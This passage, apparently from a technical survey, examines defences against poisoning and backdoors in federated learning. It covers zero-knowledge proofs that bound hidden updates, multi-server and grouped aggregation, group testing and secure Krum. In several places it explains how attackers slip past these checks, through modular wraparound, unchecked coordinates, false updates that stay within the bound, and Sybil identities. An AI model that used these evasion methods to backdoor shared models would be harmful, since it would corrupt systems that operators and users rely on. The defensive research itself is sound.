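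The same calculation can roughly estimate how long a backdoor on rare inputs would take. In the digit test, one attacker among 30 clients needed 75 rounds, a total push of 2.5B. An attacker with 0.1% of the clients would need 2,500 rounds to push as far, and one with 0.01% would need 25,000, more than the 500 to 10,000 rounds typical of federated training on phones. The CIFAR-10 backdoor needed a push of 12.5B, which would take 12,500 rounds with 0.1% of the clients. A real attack would probably take longer, because these estimates ignore honest updates that erase part of the backdoor between the attacker's updates. An attacker who planned for later rounds would shorten it.

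For a large phone network that reliably keeps out fake devices, limiting updates to about 1.5 times the median length is a sensible minimum defense. It stops an attacker from replacing the model in a single round and makes slow attacks difficult. But in a consortium of ten with one compromised member, that member controls 10% of the updates and could push the model by 2.5 times the length limit in 25 rounds.

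## Proving that a hidden update is within bounds

A server that uses secure aggregation can ask clients to clip their updates before masking them, but a malicious client can skip this step. The server cannot detect this or clip the masked update itself, because the length of a masked vector is unrelated to the length of the original update.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the server verify that a hidden value meets a stated condition without revealing anything else about the value. In RoFL, a system by Lycklama and colleagues, each client sends such a proof with its hidden update, and the server discards any update whose proof fails.

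### Committing to each coordinate

The client first has to fix its update, or it could prove something about one vector and use another. It does this with a commitment. For a coordinate u, the client picks a random number r and sends

gᵘ · hʳ,

where g and h are public elements of a group in which exponents are practically impossible to recover. The random r hides u. The client cannot later claim a different u, because it would need to know which power of g equals h.

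Multiplying two commitments adds the numbers inside them:

(gᵘ · hʳ) × (gᵛ · hˢ) = gᵘ⁺ᵛ · hʳ⁺ˢ.

The server can therefore add hidden numbers without learning them. Exponents wrap around at a prime q, which has about 253 bits in these systems. The example below uses q = 1,009 for readability. The client's update is (3, −2, 1), and the client stores −2 as 1,009 − 2 = 1,007.

### A range for every coordinate

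Suppose the server requires each coordinate to lie between −8 and 7, which is an L-infinity bound. The client adds 8 to its coordinates 3, −2 and 1 to get 11, 6 and 9, or 1011, 0110 and 1001 in binary. It then proves that each number is made up of four hidden binary digits, and that every digit b satisfies b(b − 1) = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1. A coordinate of 32 would become 40, which takes six binary digits, so the client could not produce a valid proof for it.

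RoFL uses Bulletproofs, a proof system that combines the range proofs for all d coordinates into one. If each coordinate has b bits, the combined proof consists of 2(log₂ b + log₂ d) + 4 group elements. For 262,144 coordinates of 8 bits, that is 46 elements, or about 1.5 KB. Clients must first round each coordinate to 8 or 16 bits, which lowered accuracy by less than 1% in the tests.

### A limit on the length

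An L2 bound limits the sum of the squares. With a maximum length of 5, the sum may be at most 25, and for (3, −2, 1) it is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. The proof has four steps:

1. The client commits to the squares 9, 4 and 1.
2. It proves that each of these is the square of the matching coordinate. Raising gᵘ · hʳ to the power u gives a commitment to u², so the client proves that it knows an exponent linking the two commitments.
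3. The server multiplies the three new commitments and gets a commitment to 14.
4. The client proves that the number in this commitment lies between 0 and 25.

These steps are not enough without the range proofs. A malicious client could send (32, 0, 0), which is more than six times too long. The square of 32 is 1,024, which wraps round to 15, so the sum appears to be within the limit. If every coordinate lies between −8 and 7, the sum of squares is at most 3 × 64 = 192, which is too small to wrap round. RoFL therefore enforces a range on every coordinate whenever it enforces an L2 bound. This does not restrict honest clients, because any coordinate larger than the length limit would by itself make the update too long.

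### Tying the proof to the masked update

A client could still prove that one vector is short and then mask a different one. RoFL rules this out by using the commitment itself as the masked message, with the client's mask for that coordinate as r. For each coordinate, the server multiplies the commitments from all clients and gets

g^(sum of updates) · h^(sum of masks).

The usual unmasking procedure gives the server the sum of the masks, so the server can divide out the second factor. It then has to recover the sum of the updates from an exponent. It can do this by searching because the sum has only about 32 bits, though recovering a large random number this way would be infeasible. The search took 0.39 seconds for 262,000 coordinates.

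A malicious client might also corrupt the result by using a different mask from the one it agreed on with its peers. Each client therefore sends gʳ and proves that the same r masks its update. The server multiplies the gʳ values together and checks that the product equals g raised to the sum of the masks it recovered. The clients don't each prove that they generated their mask correctly, because that would take far more computation and the server only needs the total to be correct.

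### What RoFL costs

Lycklama and colleagues measured these costs for one round with 262,000 parameters. The multiples compare the data with an unprotected update.

| | L-infinity bound | L2 bound |
|---|---|---|
| Data each client sends | 51 MB (48 times) | 75 MB (72 times) |
| Client computation, 16 virtual processors | 154 s | 157 s |
| Client computation, 2 virtual processors | 477 s | 514 s |

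The server spends another 19 to 20 seconds on each client. With 100 clients, this takes about half an hour on one machine, although the server can split the work across several.

With RoFL, a client sends about 192 bytes per coordinate under an L-infinity bound and 288 under an L2 bound, compared with 4 for an unprotected update. Almost all of this comes from each coordinate needing its own commitment and its own proof that the commitment is well formed. Under an L-infinity bound, the commitment takes 64 bytes and the proof about 128. The combined range proof adds very little. At these rates, each client training the image classifier with 1,663,370 parameters would send about 320 MB per round under an L-infinity bound or 480 MB under an L2 bound.

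The server can reduce the computation for an L-infinity bound by checking only some of the coordinates. It picks them at random after the clients have sent their commitments, so clients can no longer change their values. Checking about 3,700 of an update's 262,000 coordinates misses a violation with probability 10⁻⁸ if at least 0.5% of the coordinates exceed the bound. This cut the client's time from 154 to 9 seconds but barely reduced the data it sent.

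However, an attacker who breaks the limit in only one coordinate escapes this check about 98.6% of the time, and that coordinate can be huge. Lycklama and colleagues think such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* argues that control of a single weight may be enough to steer training, so an operator worried about such attacks should check every coordinate. With an L2 bound, the server has to check them all anyway, because one unchecked coordinate could make the sum of squares wrap around.

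For L2 bounds, RoFL can instead reduce the number of values that clients train. In one test, clients trained only 40,000 values to adjust a network with 273,000 parameters. This cut the time for a round with 48 clients from an estimated 2,250 seconds to 208, but accuracy fell from 85% to 82%. Secure aggregation without proofs took 21 seconds.

The server can also check one round's proofs while clients train for the next, which made training on that network 39% faster. If a proof then fails, the server has to abandon the new round and restore the earlier model.

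### One commitment for the whole update

Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, report under 80 seconds of client computation for updates with 250,000 coordinates. ACORN and Armadillo both commit to the whole update at once:

G₁^u₁ · G₂^u₂ · … · G_d^u_d · Hʳ.

A vector commitment to an update can be a single group element, however many coordinates the update has. In *Armadillo*, a client's commitments and proofs take up 41 to 43 KB for anything from 1,000 to 16,000 coordinates. The client's complete message for 16,000 coordinates is 660 KB, whereas RoFL would need about 4.7 MB with an L2 bound.

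Both systems prove the L2 bound using the theorem that every non-negative integer is the sum of four squares, while no negative integer is. For the update (3, −2, 1) and a limit of 25 on the sum of squares, the remainder is 25 − 14 = 11, which equals 3² + 1² + 1² + 0². The client commits to 3, 1, 1 and 0 and proves that their squares and the three squares from the update add up to 25.

Wraparound is a problem here too. The update (6, 0, 0) is too long and leaves a remainder of −11, but −11 is the same as 998 modulo 1,009, and 998 = 31² + 6² + 1² + 0². The client therefore also has to prove that none of its seven numbers exceeds a small limit, such as 8. Their squares then add up to at most 448, which is too small to wrap around, and the false proof fails because 31 is over the limit.

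A rough size check is enough. The client reveals 128 random combinations of its hidden numbers, with random noise added to keep them private. Each combination adds some of the numbers, subtracts others and leaves out about half. If any of the numbers is far too large, each combination has at most a one-half probability of staying within the permitted size, so the probability that all 128 do is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. For 16,000 coordinates, numbers certain to fail the check are about 450,000 times as large as those certain to pass. A prime with 253 digits is easily large enough to accommodate that gap.

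In ACORN, the client sends its update plus a mask, as in ordinary secure aggregation. It also commits to the update and the mask, and proves that they add up to the message. To avoid a separate proof for each coordinate, it multiplies the coordinates by 1, ρ, ρ² and so on for a random ρ and compares only the totals. Two different vectors of length d give the same total for at most d − 1 of the q possible values of ρ.

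### Aborting the round or finishing it

A server that detects cheating may still be unable to finish the round. In RoFL, the server can identify a client whose range proof fails and leave out its update. But if the masks do not add up, the server cannot tell which client cheated, so it abandons the round and tries again with other clients. A malicious client can therefore stop every round it joins by sending a valid range proof with the wrong mask. As calculated earlier, if 5% of a large population did this, only about one in 170 rounds with 100 clients would succeed.

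ACORN has two versions. ACORN-detect aborts when the masks do not match the commitments, while ACORN-robust searches for the clients responsible and removes their contributions, which takes extra rounds of messages. *Armadillo* points out that the server in ACORN-detect also aborts if an honest client disconnects between two particular steps, even if nobody has cheated. Fixing this flaw adds one round.

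*EIFFeL* (2021) describes a system that removes malformed updates and can enforce any condition on an update. Each client splits its update into secret shares for all the other clients, who then check it together. In a test with 100 clients and 10% poisoning, EIFFeL trained an MNIST classifier to the same accuracy as training without an attack, at 2.4 seconds per round. But each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients, so ten times as many clients means a hundred times as much work for each. *Armadillo* marks EIFFeL as robust in its comparison table, meaning that it always delivers a correct sum, but says in its discussion of related work that EIFFeL does not guarantee this.

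Armadillo finishes in three rounds for any number of clients. Each client encrypts its update with a short key of 256 numbers and splits the key among a committee of 512 clients.

1. Every client sends its encrypted update, its proofs and the encrypted shares of its key.
2. The server discards clients whose proofs fail and forwards the remaining shares to the committee. A member who receives a share that doesn't match the client's commitment sends the server evidence of this.
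3. The server announces the final list of clients. Each committee member adds up its shares for the clients on that list and returns only the total.

The server uses these totals to reconstruct the sum of the keys, which decrypts the sum of the updates. Error correction means this still works if a few committee members return false totals. To remove a cheating client, the server only has to leave it out of both sums, since there are no masks to repair.

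ACORN-robust needs 6 rounds plus a number that grows with log n, where n is the number of clients. For 1,000 clients, *Armadillo* puts the total at 9 rounds if 1% of them are malicious and 13 if 10% are, with a 90% chance of finishing within that many rounds. More rounds also mean a longer wait in each one. If a protocol can lose 10% of its clients in total, it can lose 3.3% per round over three rounds but only 1.1% over nine. In simulations with 1,000 clients, the server therefore had to wait 12 seconds per round for Armadillo and at least 22.5 for ACORN-robust. The complete protocol took 37 to 55 seconds for Armadillo and at least 203 to 341 seconds for ACORN-robust. *Armadillo* reports this comparison of its own protocol with ACORN-robust, whose computation had to be estimated because no implementation existed.

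The table follows *Armadillo*'s comparison and omits constant factors from the client's work.

| System | Rounds | Client's work | Can it finish despite cheating? | Trust required for privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 4 | dn² | *Armadillo* is inconsistent | uses a public bulletin board |
| RoFL | 6 | d log n | not if masks are wrong | claims to withstand a malicious server |
| ACORN-detect | 7 (after the fix) | d log n | no | claims to withstand a malicious server |
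| ACORN-robust | 6 + log n | d log n + log² n | yes | honest-but-curious server |
| Armadillo | 3 | d + committee size; n + committee size for members | yes | honest-but-curious server |

The two claims about malicious servers should be treated with caution. *Armadillo* argues that the usual method of proving such claims fails once clients have committed to their masks, and that neither system comes with a formal proof. This doesn't mean anyone has found an attack on either system.

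ACORN-robust and Armadillo depend on an honest-but-curious server because of how they remove cheating clients. In ACORN-robust, the server recovers the masks of any client that misbehaves, so a lying server could falsely accuse an honest client and read its update. In Armadillo, a lying server could forward an honest client's share with the wrong commitment, and the committee member's complaint would reveal that share.

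Armadillo's main settings are designed for at most 5% of clients being corrupt and at most 5% dropping out. With these settings, a randomly chosen committee of 512 is unsuitable with a probability of about 2⁻⁵². To tolerate 10% of each, the committee needs 832 members. The committee always needs more than 255 members, so the design suits phone networks but not a consortium of ten hospitals. The tests stop at about 16,000 coordinates, about a hundredth as many as the image classifier has. At that size, a client needs about 15 seconds of computation on a single thread.

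### Splitting the update between several servers

Proofs become much faster to check if clients can rely on several servers that do not all collude. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes such a system for collecting statistics. With two servers, a client can split a coordinate of value 3 into the shares 617 and 395, which add up to 1,012, or 3 modulo 1,009. Each share looks random on its own. Each server adds up the shares it receives from all clients, and the two totals together give the sum of the clients' values.

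The servers also have to check that the hidden update is valid. They can add shares without communicating, but multiplying hidden numbers is harder, and both squares and range checks require it. The client therefore does the multiplications and helps the servers verify them. For (3, −2, 1), the procedure is as follows:

1. The client constructs two polynomials, f and g, that both take the values 3, −2 and 1 at the points 1, 2 and 3. It chooses their values at 0 at random.
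2. It multiplies them to get h, which takes the values 9, 4 and 1 at the same points, and sends each server a share of h.
3. The servers check at a random point that f times g equals h, without revealing the coordinates to one another.

If the client lies about a square, f times g differs from h. Two different polynomials of degree 6 or less agree at no more than 6 points, so checking at a random point from a large field almost certainly exposes the lie. The servers exchange only a few hundred bytes per client. In a test with five servers around the world, Prio slowed data collection by a factor of 5.7 compared with a system without privacy, while conventional zero-knowledge proofs slowed it by a factor of 267.

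Prio keeps the clients' data private as long as at least one server is honest, but it guarantees a correct result only if all the servers are honest. Lycklama and colleagues report, based on conversations with companies, that organisations have struggled to set up independent servers, even with an outside non-profit as a partner. A consortium may find this easier, since two hospitals that don't trust each other could each run a server.

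A common specification is well advanced but unfinished. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies Prio3, a general-purpose protocol based on Prio. The 14 August 2026 version was still an Internet-Draft. It comes from a research group of the Internet Research Task Force and is intended for publication as an Informational document, which would not make it a formal internet standard.

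### False updates inside the bound

A valid proof shows only that an update meets the stated condition, and a false update can meet it too. If the maximum length is 5, a malicious client can send (−4, 3, 0), which has a length of 5 and points almost directly away from the honest update (3, −2, 1). The server has to accept it. The attacks that succeeded under a norm bound in the previous section would therefore also succeed against any of these systems. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh acknowledge the same limit for Prio, which can reject a car's reported speed of 100,000 km/h but not a plausible false speed.

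The server can impose other conditions besides a length limit. EIFFeL supports any condition on a single update, and so can RoFL, although RoFL's optimisations may not apply. If the server has a small clean dataset, it could publish its own update as a reference and require every client's update to point in a broadly similar direction, much as FLTrust does. With (3, −2, 1) as the reference, this would exclude (−4, 3, 0). The attacker would then look for the most harmful update that still meets the condition.

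Krum and the trimmed mean are harder to turn into a condition that a client can prove about its own update. The client doesn't know what the other clients sent, so it cannot prove on its own that its update lies close to theirs, or that its value is not among the f largest.

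## Applying a robust rule to sums of small groups

A server can compare groups of clients under secure aggregation if it receives several sums instead of one. It divides the n clients at random into k groups, and each group runs secure aggregation separately. The server applies the median, Krum or another robust rule to the k group averages, as in bucketing, but doesn't see individual updates within a group. If each group has only one client, this is robust aggregation without privacy, while putting all n clients in a single group gives secure aggregation without robustness. *Giskard* (2026) describes an earlier system of this kind, SHARE, and *DSFL* (2025) proposes a version with two servers.

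### How many groups a rule needs

One malicious client can spoil its group's average, so in the worst case f malicious clients spoil f of the k averages. The median needs a majority of correct values, so k must be at least 2f + 1. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 groups and Bulyan at least 4f + 3. The table applies these minimums to n = 100.

| f | Median | Krum | Bulyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 groups of 9 or 10 | 13 groups of 7 or 8 | 23 groups of 4 or 5 |
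| 7 | 15 groups of 6 or 7 | 17 groups of 5 or 6 | 31 groups of 3 or 4 |
| 20 | 41 groups of 2 or 3 | 43 groups of 2 or 3 | 83 groups, most with a single client |

Summing updates in groups of two gives clients almost no privacy. In the text model whose updates show which words a user typed, anyone who sees the sum of two clients' updates can narrow down who typed each word to those two people.

For groups of s clients, the median's condition requires the malicious share f/n to be below 1/(2s). This limit is 5% for groups of 10 and 0.5% for groups of 100, regardless of how many clients take part.

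Larger rounds help because the malicious share of a large sample stays closer to its expected value. Suppose 0.1% of a phone population is malicious and the operator wants 99% confidence that none of 1,000 rounds includes more than f malicious phones. With 100 phones per round, f must be 3, which gives seven groups of 14 or 15. With 5,000 phones per round, f must be 17, which gives 35 groups of about 143. A consortium of ten hospitals with f = 1 could form only three groups of three or four for the median, or five pairs for Krum.

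### Random placement compared with the worst case

When groups are random, malicious clients sometimes land in the same group, so they spoil fewer groups than in the worst case, where each is in a different group. If a share q of the clients is malicious, a random group of s clients has no malicious member with probability about (1 − q)ˢ. This probability exceeds one half when s is below about 0.69/q, compared with a worst-case limit of 0.5/q. For q = 5%, the largest usable group size rises from 9 to 13.

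An operator can't use all of this gain, because the number of spoiled groups varies between rounds. If 5 of 100 clients are malicious and the server forms ten groups of ten, the median is unsafe only when all five land in different groups, which happens in 33% of random divisions. If 20 of 99 clients are malicious and the server forms 33 groups of three, the spoiled groups are a majority in 47% of divisions.

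Placing clients in groups at random helps more in large rounds. If 5,000 clients are split at random into 100 groups of 50, then 50 malicious clients spoil about 40 groups on average, and almost never the worst-case 50. In a round of 100 clients, it is safer to use the worst-case count.

### What grouping costs the honest clients

A rule that discards a spoiled average also discards the honest clients in that group. With f = 5 and 11 groups, the five spoiled groups can contain 41 honest clients.

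Averaging within groups also hides a malicious update, though less than summing over all the clients does. Suppose honest values in some coordinate have standard deviation σ and each group has nine clients. The averages of honest groups then have a standard deviation of σ/3. A malicious value 6σ from the mean would be obvious among individual updates, but it moves its group's average by only 0.67σ, or two standard deviations of the group averages. In general, averaging over s clients divides the malicious deviation by s but the honest standard deviation by only √s.

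Averaging a group of s updates divides a malicious update's deviation by s, but the attacker can cancel this by multiplying the deviation by s beforehand. A norm bound enforced with zero-knowledge proofs would limit this, because an update of length at most B contributes at most B/s to its group's average.

Grouping also gives the malicious clients more influence over the rule. If the server could see 100 individual values and five were extremely high, the median would move by about 0.07σ. With 11 groups of nine and five spoiled averages, the median is the highest of the six honest averages, which on average lies 0.42σ above the honest mean, about six times as far.

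Grouping does make Krum's result much less noisy, because Krum now selects the average of nine clients' updates instead of one client's update.

### When regrouping exposes individual updates

Each group sum is an equation in the clients' updates. If the same clients take part in every round and the server keeps redrawing the groups, it collects more equations. The sums of any one round add up to the same total, so each round after the first adds at most k − 1 new equations. The server can solve for all n updates once

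1 + R(k − 1) ≥ n,

where R is the number of rounds, provided that the equations are independent. For 100 clients this takes at least 10 rounds with 11 groups, but only 3 rounds with 41 groups. Some individual updates may come out sooner. If the server had always added up all 100 clients, it would still have only one equation.

This works only while the updates barely change between rounds, as they do near the end of training. A server can also keep the updates nearly constant by sending out the same model several times, as So and colleagues note. If the updates change substantially, each round adds n new unknowns, and the server never has enough equations to solve for them.

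*Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) describes an attack that recovers individual updates from their sums. It first reconstructs the record of who took part in each round, using the sums and how often each client participated, though a server that assigns the groups itself already has that record.

Keeping the groups fixed prevents this, because the server sees sums over the same k groups however long training runs. But an honest hospital that shares a group with a malicious one may then lose its influence in every round. The choice matters most for a consortium. If a phone takes part only once, its update enters only one group sum, so regrouping gives the server no second equation containing that update.

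### Protocols with random groups

Zhu and colleagues combine random groups with the estimators that search for the worst direction, filtering and no-regret. If the guarantee may fail with probability δ, their theorem sets the number of groups at about

k = 2f + ln(1/δ).

For n = 100 and δ = 1%, this gives 14 groups of about seven clients when f = 5, and 44 groups of two or three when f = 20. If honest clients have similar data and the loss is strongly convex, the trained model's error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. Without groups, the bound for the same estimators has an extra factor that grows with ln d.

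These group counts are better treated as minimums. Five spoiled groups out of 14 is 36%, which exceeds the one-third limit that Zhu and colleagues give for no-regret without grouping. The theorem also contains an unspecified constant that further restricts the malicious share.

The experiments supported grouping less than the theorem did. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, filtering and no-regret performed consistently well on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without groups, but less well with them. This is consistent with the calculation above, since 20 malicious clients corrupt a much larger share of groups than of individual updates.

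Zhu and colleagues prove that an honest-but-curious server learns nothing beyond the group averages, assuming it doesn't control any clients. That is a strong assumption for small groups. In a group of two, a server that controls one client can subtract that client's update and recover the other. If the server controls 5 of 100 clients and draws new pairs each round, an honest client has a 5% chance of having its update exposed in each round and a 99% chance of having it exposed at least once over 100 rounds.

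*CQSA* (Nath and Kasyap, 2026) uses small groups partly because its clients add up updates by encoding them in a shared quantum state, which becomes unreliable as more clients join. The server randomly forms new groups of four or five each round so that attackers can't predict who will be together. It can then apply Krum, the median or another rule to the group results. With groups of five, the median tolerates a malicious share of less than 10% in the worst case.

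In their encoding, each client reports its largest coordinate, and the server scales everyone's updates by the largest value reported. A malicious client could report an enormous value and shrink the honest clients' signals until the server could no longer measure them, and no rule applied afterwards can repair this.

### Finding malicious clients with overlapping groups

If groups don't overlap, the server can identify a bad sum but not the member who caused it. Group testing, a method for finding a few infected people with fewer than one test per person, uses overlapping groups to narrow down the suspects.

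Suppose nine clients form a 3 × 3 grid, and each row and each column is a group. The server receives six sums, each over three clients. If one client is malicious, the sums for one row and one column look abnormal, and the malicious client is the one where they cross. Two malicious clients in different rows and columns affect two rows and two columns, which cross at four clients, so two honest clients also come under suspicion. Three malicious clients on the diagonal affect all six sums, and the server learns nothing about which clients are malicious.

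Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023), in *FedGT*, apply this to federated learning with 15 clients in eight overlapping groups of four. The server proceeds as follows:

1. It tests each group's average model on a small validation dataset of 100 examples.
2. It clusters the groups by their test results and by the main direction in which their final layers differ.
3. It treats the cluster with the best results as clean and all other groups as suspicious.
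4. It calculates how likely each client is to be malicious given these results, allowing for a 5% error rate in the tests.
5. It excludes the most suspicious clients and runs secure aggregation over the others.

The method needs at least one clean group. In step 3, the server always labels some cluster clean, so if every group contains a malicious client, it can mistakenly classify malicious clients as benign. With perfect tests and up to five randomly placed malicious clients, the probability that all eight groups contain at least one is at most 20%.

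In the main test on CIFAR-10, the malicious clients labelled horses as deer. The table gives the results with five malicious clients after 30 rounds. One version of FedGT excludes as many clients as it estimates to be malicious, while the other excludes every client above a suspicion threshold.

| Defence | Horses classified as deer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 78.1% |
| Geometric median under secure aggregation | 25.2% | 79.7% |
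| FedGT, estimated number excluded | 18–19% | 79.5% |
| FedGT, threshold | 5.3% | 76.5% |
| Excluding exactly the malicious clients | 3.7% | 80.5% |

The threshold version almost eliminated the attack, but it also excluded honest clients, which made overall accuracy lower than with no defence. The loss of accuracy was larger on skin photographs with uneven data, where the attackers labelled melanomas as moles. With five malicious clients, the threshold version reduced the share of melanomas classified as moles from 38.7% to 17.7%, but balanced accuracy, the average over all classes, fell from 60.3% to 54.9%. When the attackers instead shifted every label, the geometric median matched or outperformed FedGT on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

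These tests favour the defence because the attackers only falsified data and the server judged the groups by how well they recognised the class under attack. A server could monitor every class, as Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest, but it can't test for a backdoor whose trigger it doesn't know.

The group test takes about twice as much communication as an ordinary round. In the experiments, the server ran it only once, in the first or fifth round, so a client that began its attack later would have escaped detection. Repeating the test would address this but require more communication.

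### How much privacy overlapping groups leave

Overlapping groups can protect clients less than their size suggests. If the server knows the sums of client updates A + B + C and B + C + D, it can subtract one from the other and get A − D, which involves only two clients. Xhemrishi and colleagues therefore find the weighted combination of group sums that involves the fewest clients. If that number is r, they treat the privacy as equal to that of secure aggregation over r clients. For their eight groups, r is 4.

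This measure ignores the weights. A combination in which one client has a much larger weight than another nearly reveals that client's update, as So and colleagues point out. The measure also leaves out the sum the server collects after excluding a client. In the grid, the three row sums give the total for all nine clients, so a later sum over the other eight can expose the excluded client's update, just as rerunning a round without a suspect does.

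### An attacker with many false identities

In a Sybil attack, one attacker joins under many false identities. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) describes federated systems that clients can join and leave freely as inherently vulnerable to this attack. Grouping makes the attack much easier, because the attacker needs to corrupt a majority of the groups instead of a majority of the clients.

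Suppose a round has 1,000 honest clients. If the server sees individual updates and takes the median, the attacker needs about 1,000 false clients to control it. If the server forms random groups of 10, about 72 false clients spoil half the groups on average. The attacker doesn't need to influence the placement, since random assignment spreads its clients across the groups. Smaller groups would raise the number of false clients it needs, but would hide less about each client's update.

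*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested rules that use individual updates against clients with false identities. Robust rules withstood these false clients when they were a minority. FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose past updates resemble one another, withstood a 60% majority of identical false clients. But when the attacker adapted its updates to FoolsGold, five false clients held all the weight by round 26. A server that sees only group sums can't use FoolsGold, even against identical false clients, because it has no individual histories to compare.

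## Running a robust rule on updates that stay hidden

A server that learns only the sum of the updates cannot run Krum, but a protocol can compute more than a sum. Krum needs the distances between updates, and Multi-Krum also needs the average of the updates it selects. Neither rule requires anyone to read an individual update. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute these quantities from data that none of them can see. It requires much more communication than a secure sum, and most designs also assume that certain parties do not collude.

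### Two servers with half the data each

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2020), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning*, use two servers. As in Prio, each client splits its update into two shares that add up to it, and sends one to each server. The servers then do the following:

1. For each pair of clients, each server subtracts one client's share from the other's. This gives the servers shares of the difference between the two updates.
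2. Together they square every coordinate of the difference and add up the squares. Only server 2 receives the total, which is the squared distance.
3. Server 2 runs Krum, Multi-Krum or another distance rule. It gives each client a weight, such as 1 if the rule selects its update and 0 if not, and splits the weights into shares.
4. Together the servers multiply each update by its weight and add up the results. Only server 1 receives the total, which it uses to update the public model.

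Each server can subtract shares on its own. Squaring is harder because (s₁ + s₂)² includes the product 2s₁s₂, and each server knows only one of s₁ and s₂. The servers therefore use a Beaver triple, which is two random numbers a and b and their product c. They hold all three only as shares.

Suppose the difference in some coordinate is 4, so its square is 16, and the triple is a = 10, b = 20 and c = 200. The servers reveal 4 − a = −6 and 4 − b = −16 to each other. Neither server knows a or b, so these two numbers tell them nothing about the 4. The square equals

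c + (−6) × b + (−16) × a + (−6) × (−16).

Both servers have the multipliers −6 and −16, so each can evaluate the formula on its own shares. Server 1 also adds the last term, 96.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Share of b | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Share of c | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Share of the square | 150 − 78 − 64 + 96 = 104 | 50 − 42 − 96 = −88 | 16 |

Real shares are random numbers from a much larger range, and the servers need new triples for every multiplication. Triples don't depend on the clients' data, so the servers can prepare them in advance. He and colleagues assume that the triples are ready and don't include preparing them in their measurements.

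The protocol gives exactly the same result as running the rule on visible updates. This is a problem with Krum, whose result is one client's complete update. Anyone who follows the public model could work out that update, and server 2 knows which client sent it. The operator should therefore use Multi-Krum with a large m, although the experiments used Krum.

He and colleagues also write that clients don't have to round their updates to whole numbers. This holds for adding shares that wrap around, but not for multiplying them. If numbers wrap around every 2 units, 0.5 and 2.5 represent the same value. Multiplying them by 0.5 gives 0.25 and 1.25, which represent different values. The robust version therefore needs whole numbers.

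### The cost of comparing every pair

100 clients form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. For a model with a million parameters, computing the distance between one pair's updates takes a million multiplications, so the servers need about 5 billion per round. An ordinary processor can do this in seconds when the numbers are visible. When the numbers are split into shares, the servers must also exchange two masked numbers for each multiplication. At four bytes per number, each server sends the other about 40 GB, which takes more than five minutes over a 1 Gbps connection.

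The servers can reduce this by masking each update once instead of each difference. They then exchange only 100 masked updates, about 400 MB in each direction, and calculate the distances from the inner products of the updates. The number of multiplications stays about the same.

Each client uploads twice as much data as it would without protection, then waits for the new model. If a client disconnects, the servers leave out its shares and have no masks to repair.

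He and colleagues tested the protocol with five clients and 1.2 million parameters, simulating everything on one laptop, and describe the extra time for robustness as moderate. They say that overhead grows linearly with the number of clients, which is true of the clients' uploads but not of the distance calculations, because those are done for each pair of clients. Five clients form only 10 pairs, while 100 clients form 4,950.

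### Shares held by the clients

Many operators cannot find a second independent server. BREA, the protocol of So and colleagues, needs only one because the clients hold the shares for one another. Each client picks a random polynomial whose value at 0 is its update, and sends every other client the polynomial's value at a different point. Any T clients can pool their shares without learning the update, where T is chosen in advance.

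For example, let T = 1 and suppose two clients have the values 7 and 3. They choose the polynomials 7 + 2θ and 3 + 5θ. Three clients receive the values of both polynomials at θ = 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and each squares the difference between its two shares.

| Point θ | Share of 7 | Share of 3 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 13 | 4 |
| 3 | 13 | 18 | 25 |

The squared differences lie on the polynomial (4 − 3θ)², which equals 16 at θ = 0. The server recovers this value from the three answers as 3 × 1 − 3 × 4 + 25 = 16, the squared distance between 7 and 3. It does the same for every pair, runs Multi-Krum and announces which clients it has selected. The clients then add up their shares of the selected updates, and the server recovers the sum from these totals. Honest clients can refuse to answer if the server selects too few clients, since the sum might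 expose an individual update.

Squaring doubles the degree of the polynomial to 2T, so the server needs 2T + 1 correct answers. It needs one more for each client that drops out and two more for each client that lies. If D is the number of dropouts, So and colleagues require

n ≥ 2f + 1 + max(m + 2, D + 2T).

The experiments used 40 clients, with settings of f = 12 malicious clients, T = 7 colluding clients and m = 13 selected updates. These settings allow for only one dropout. Ten hospitals with f = 1 could select up to five updates and tolerate three colluding members and one dropout.

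In BREA, every client computes the distances between all pairs of updates, working on its shares of them. With 100 clients and a million parameters, each client does about 5 billion multiplications per round. It also sends about 400 MB of shares and receives the same amount. This is feasible for a hospital's server but unrealistic for most phones.

In the test, BREA trained an MNIST classifier about as fast as plain averaging did without an attack. But the 12 malicious clients sent random vectors, the kind of attack Krum handles best. The BREA paper derives how the overhead grows but does not report running times.

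### Two gaps in BREA's protection

Clients in BREA must publish commitments to prove that the shares they hand out belong to one polynomial. These commitments include ψᵘ for every coordinate u of the update, where ψ is a public number. So et al. argue that nobody can recover u because finding the exponent is intractable. But it is intractable only if u could be any of an enormous number of values.

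In their test, clients round each coordinate to a multiple of 1/1,024. A coordinate between −1 and 1 then has only 2,049 possible values, so anyone can raise ψ to each of those powers and find the one that matches the commitment. The published commitments therefore reveal the updates. RoFL avoids this by multiplying each commitment by a random factor, and BREA would need something similar.

The other gap is in robustness. BREA calculates distances modulo a prime p, which is 2³² − 5 in the test, and So and colleagues assume that p is large enough to prevent wraparound. A malicious client can violate that assumption. If it adds 64 to one coordinate, the scaled value rises by 64 × 1,024 = 65,536, and the square of that is 2³², which wraps round to 5.

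If honest clients barely differ in that coordinate, the malicious update appears almost as close to theirs as it did before the change. If Multi-Krum selects it among 13 updates, it shifts the average in that coordinate by almost 5. Proofs that every coordinate lies within a permitted range would prevent this, but they would add overhead.

### What the distances reveal

Distances between updates can reveal which clients have similar data. Among ten hospitals, two children's hospitals might send updates that are close to each other and far from the rest. A server operator who knows that one of them treats children could guess that the other does too.

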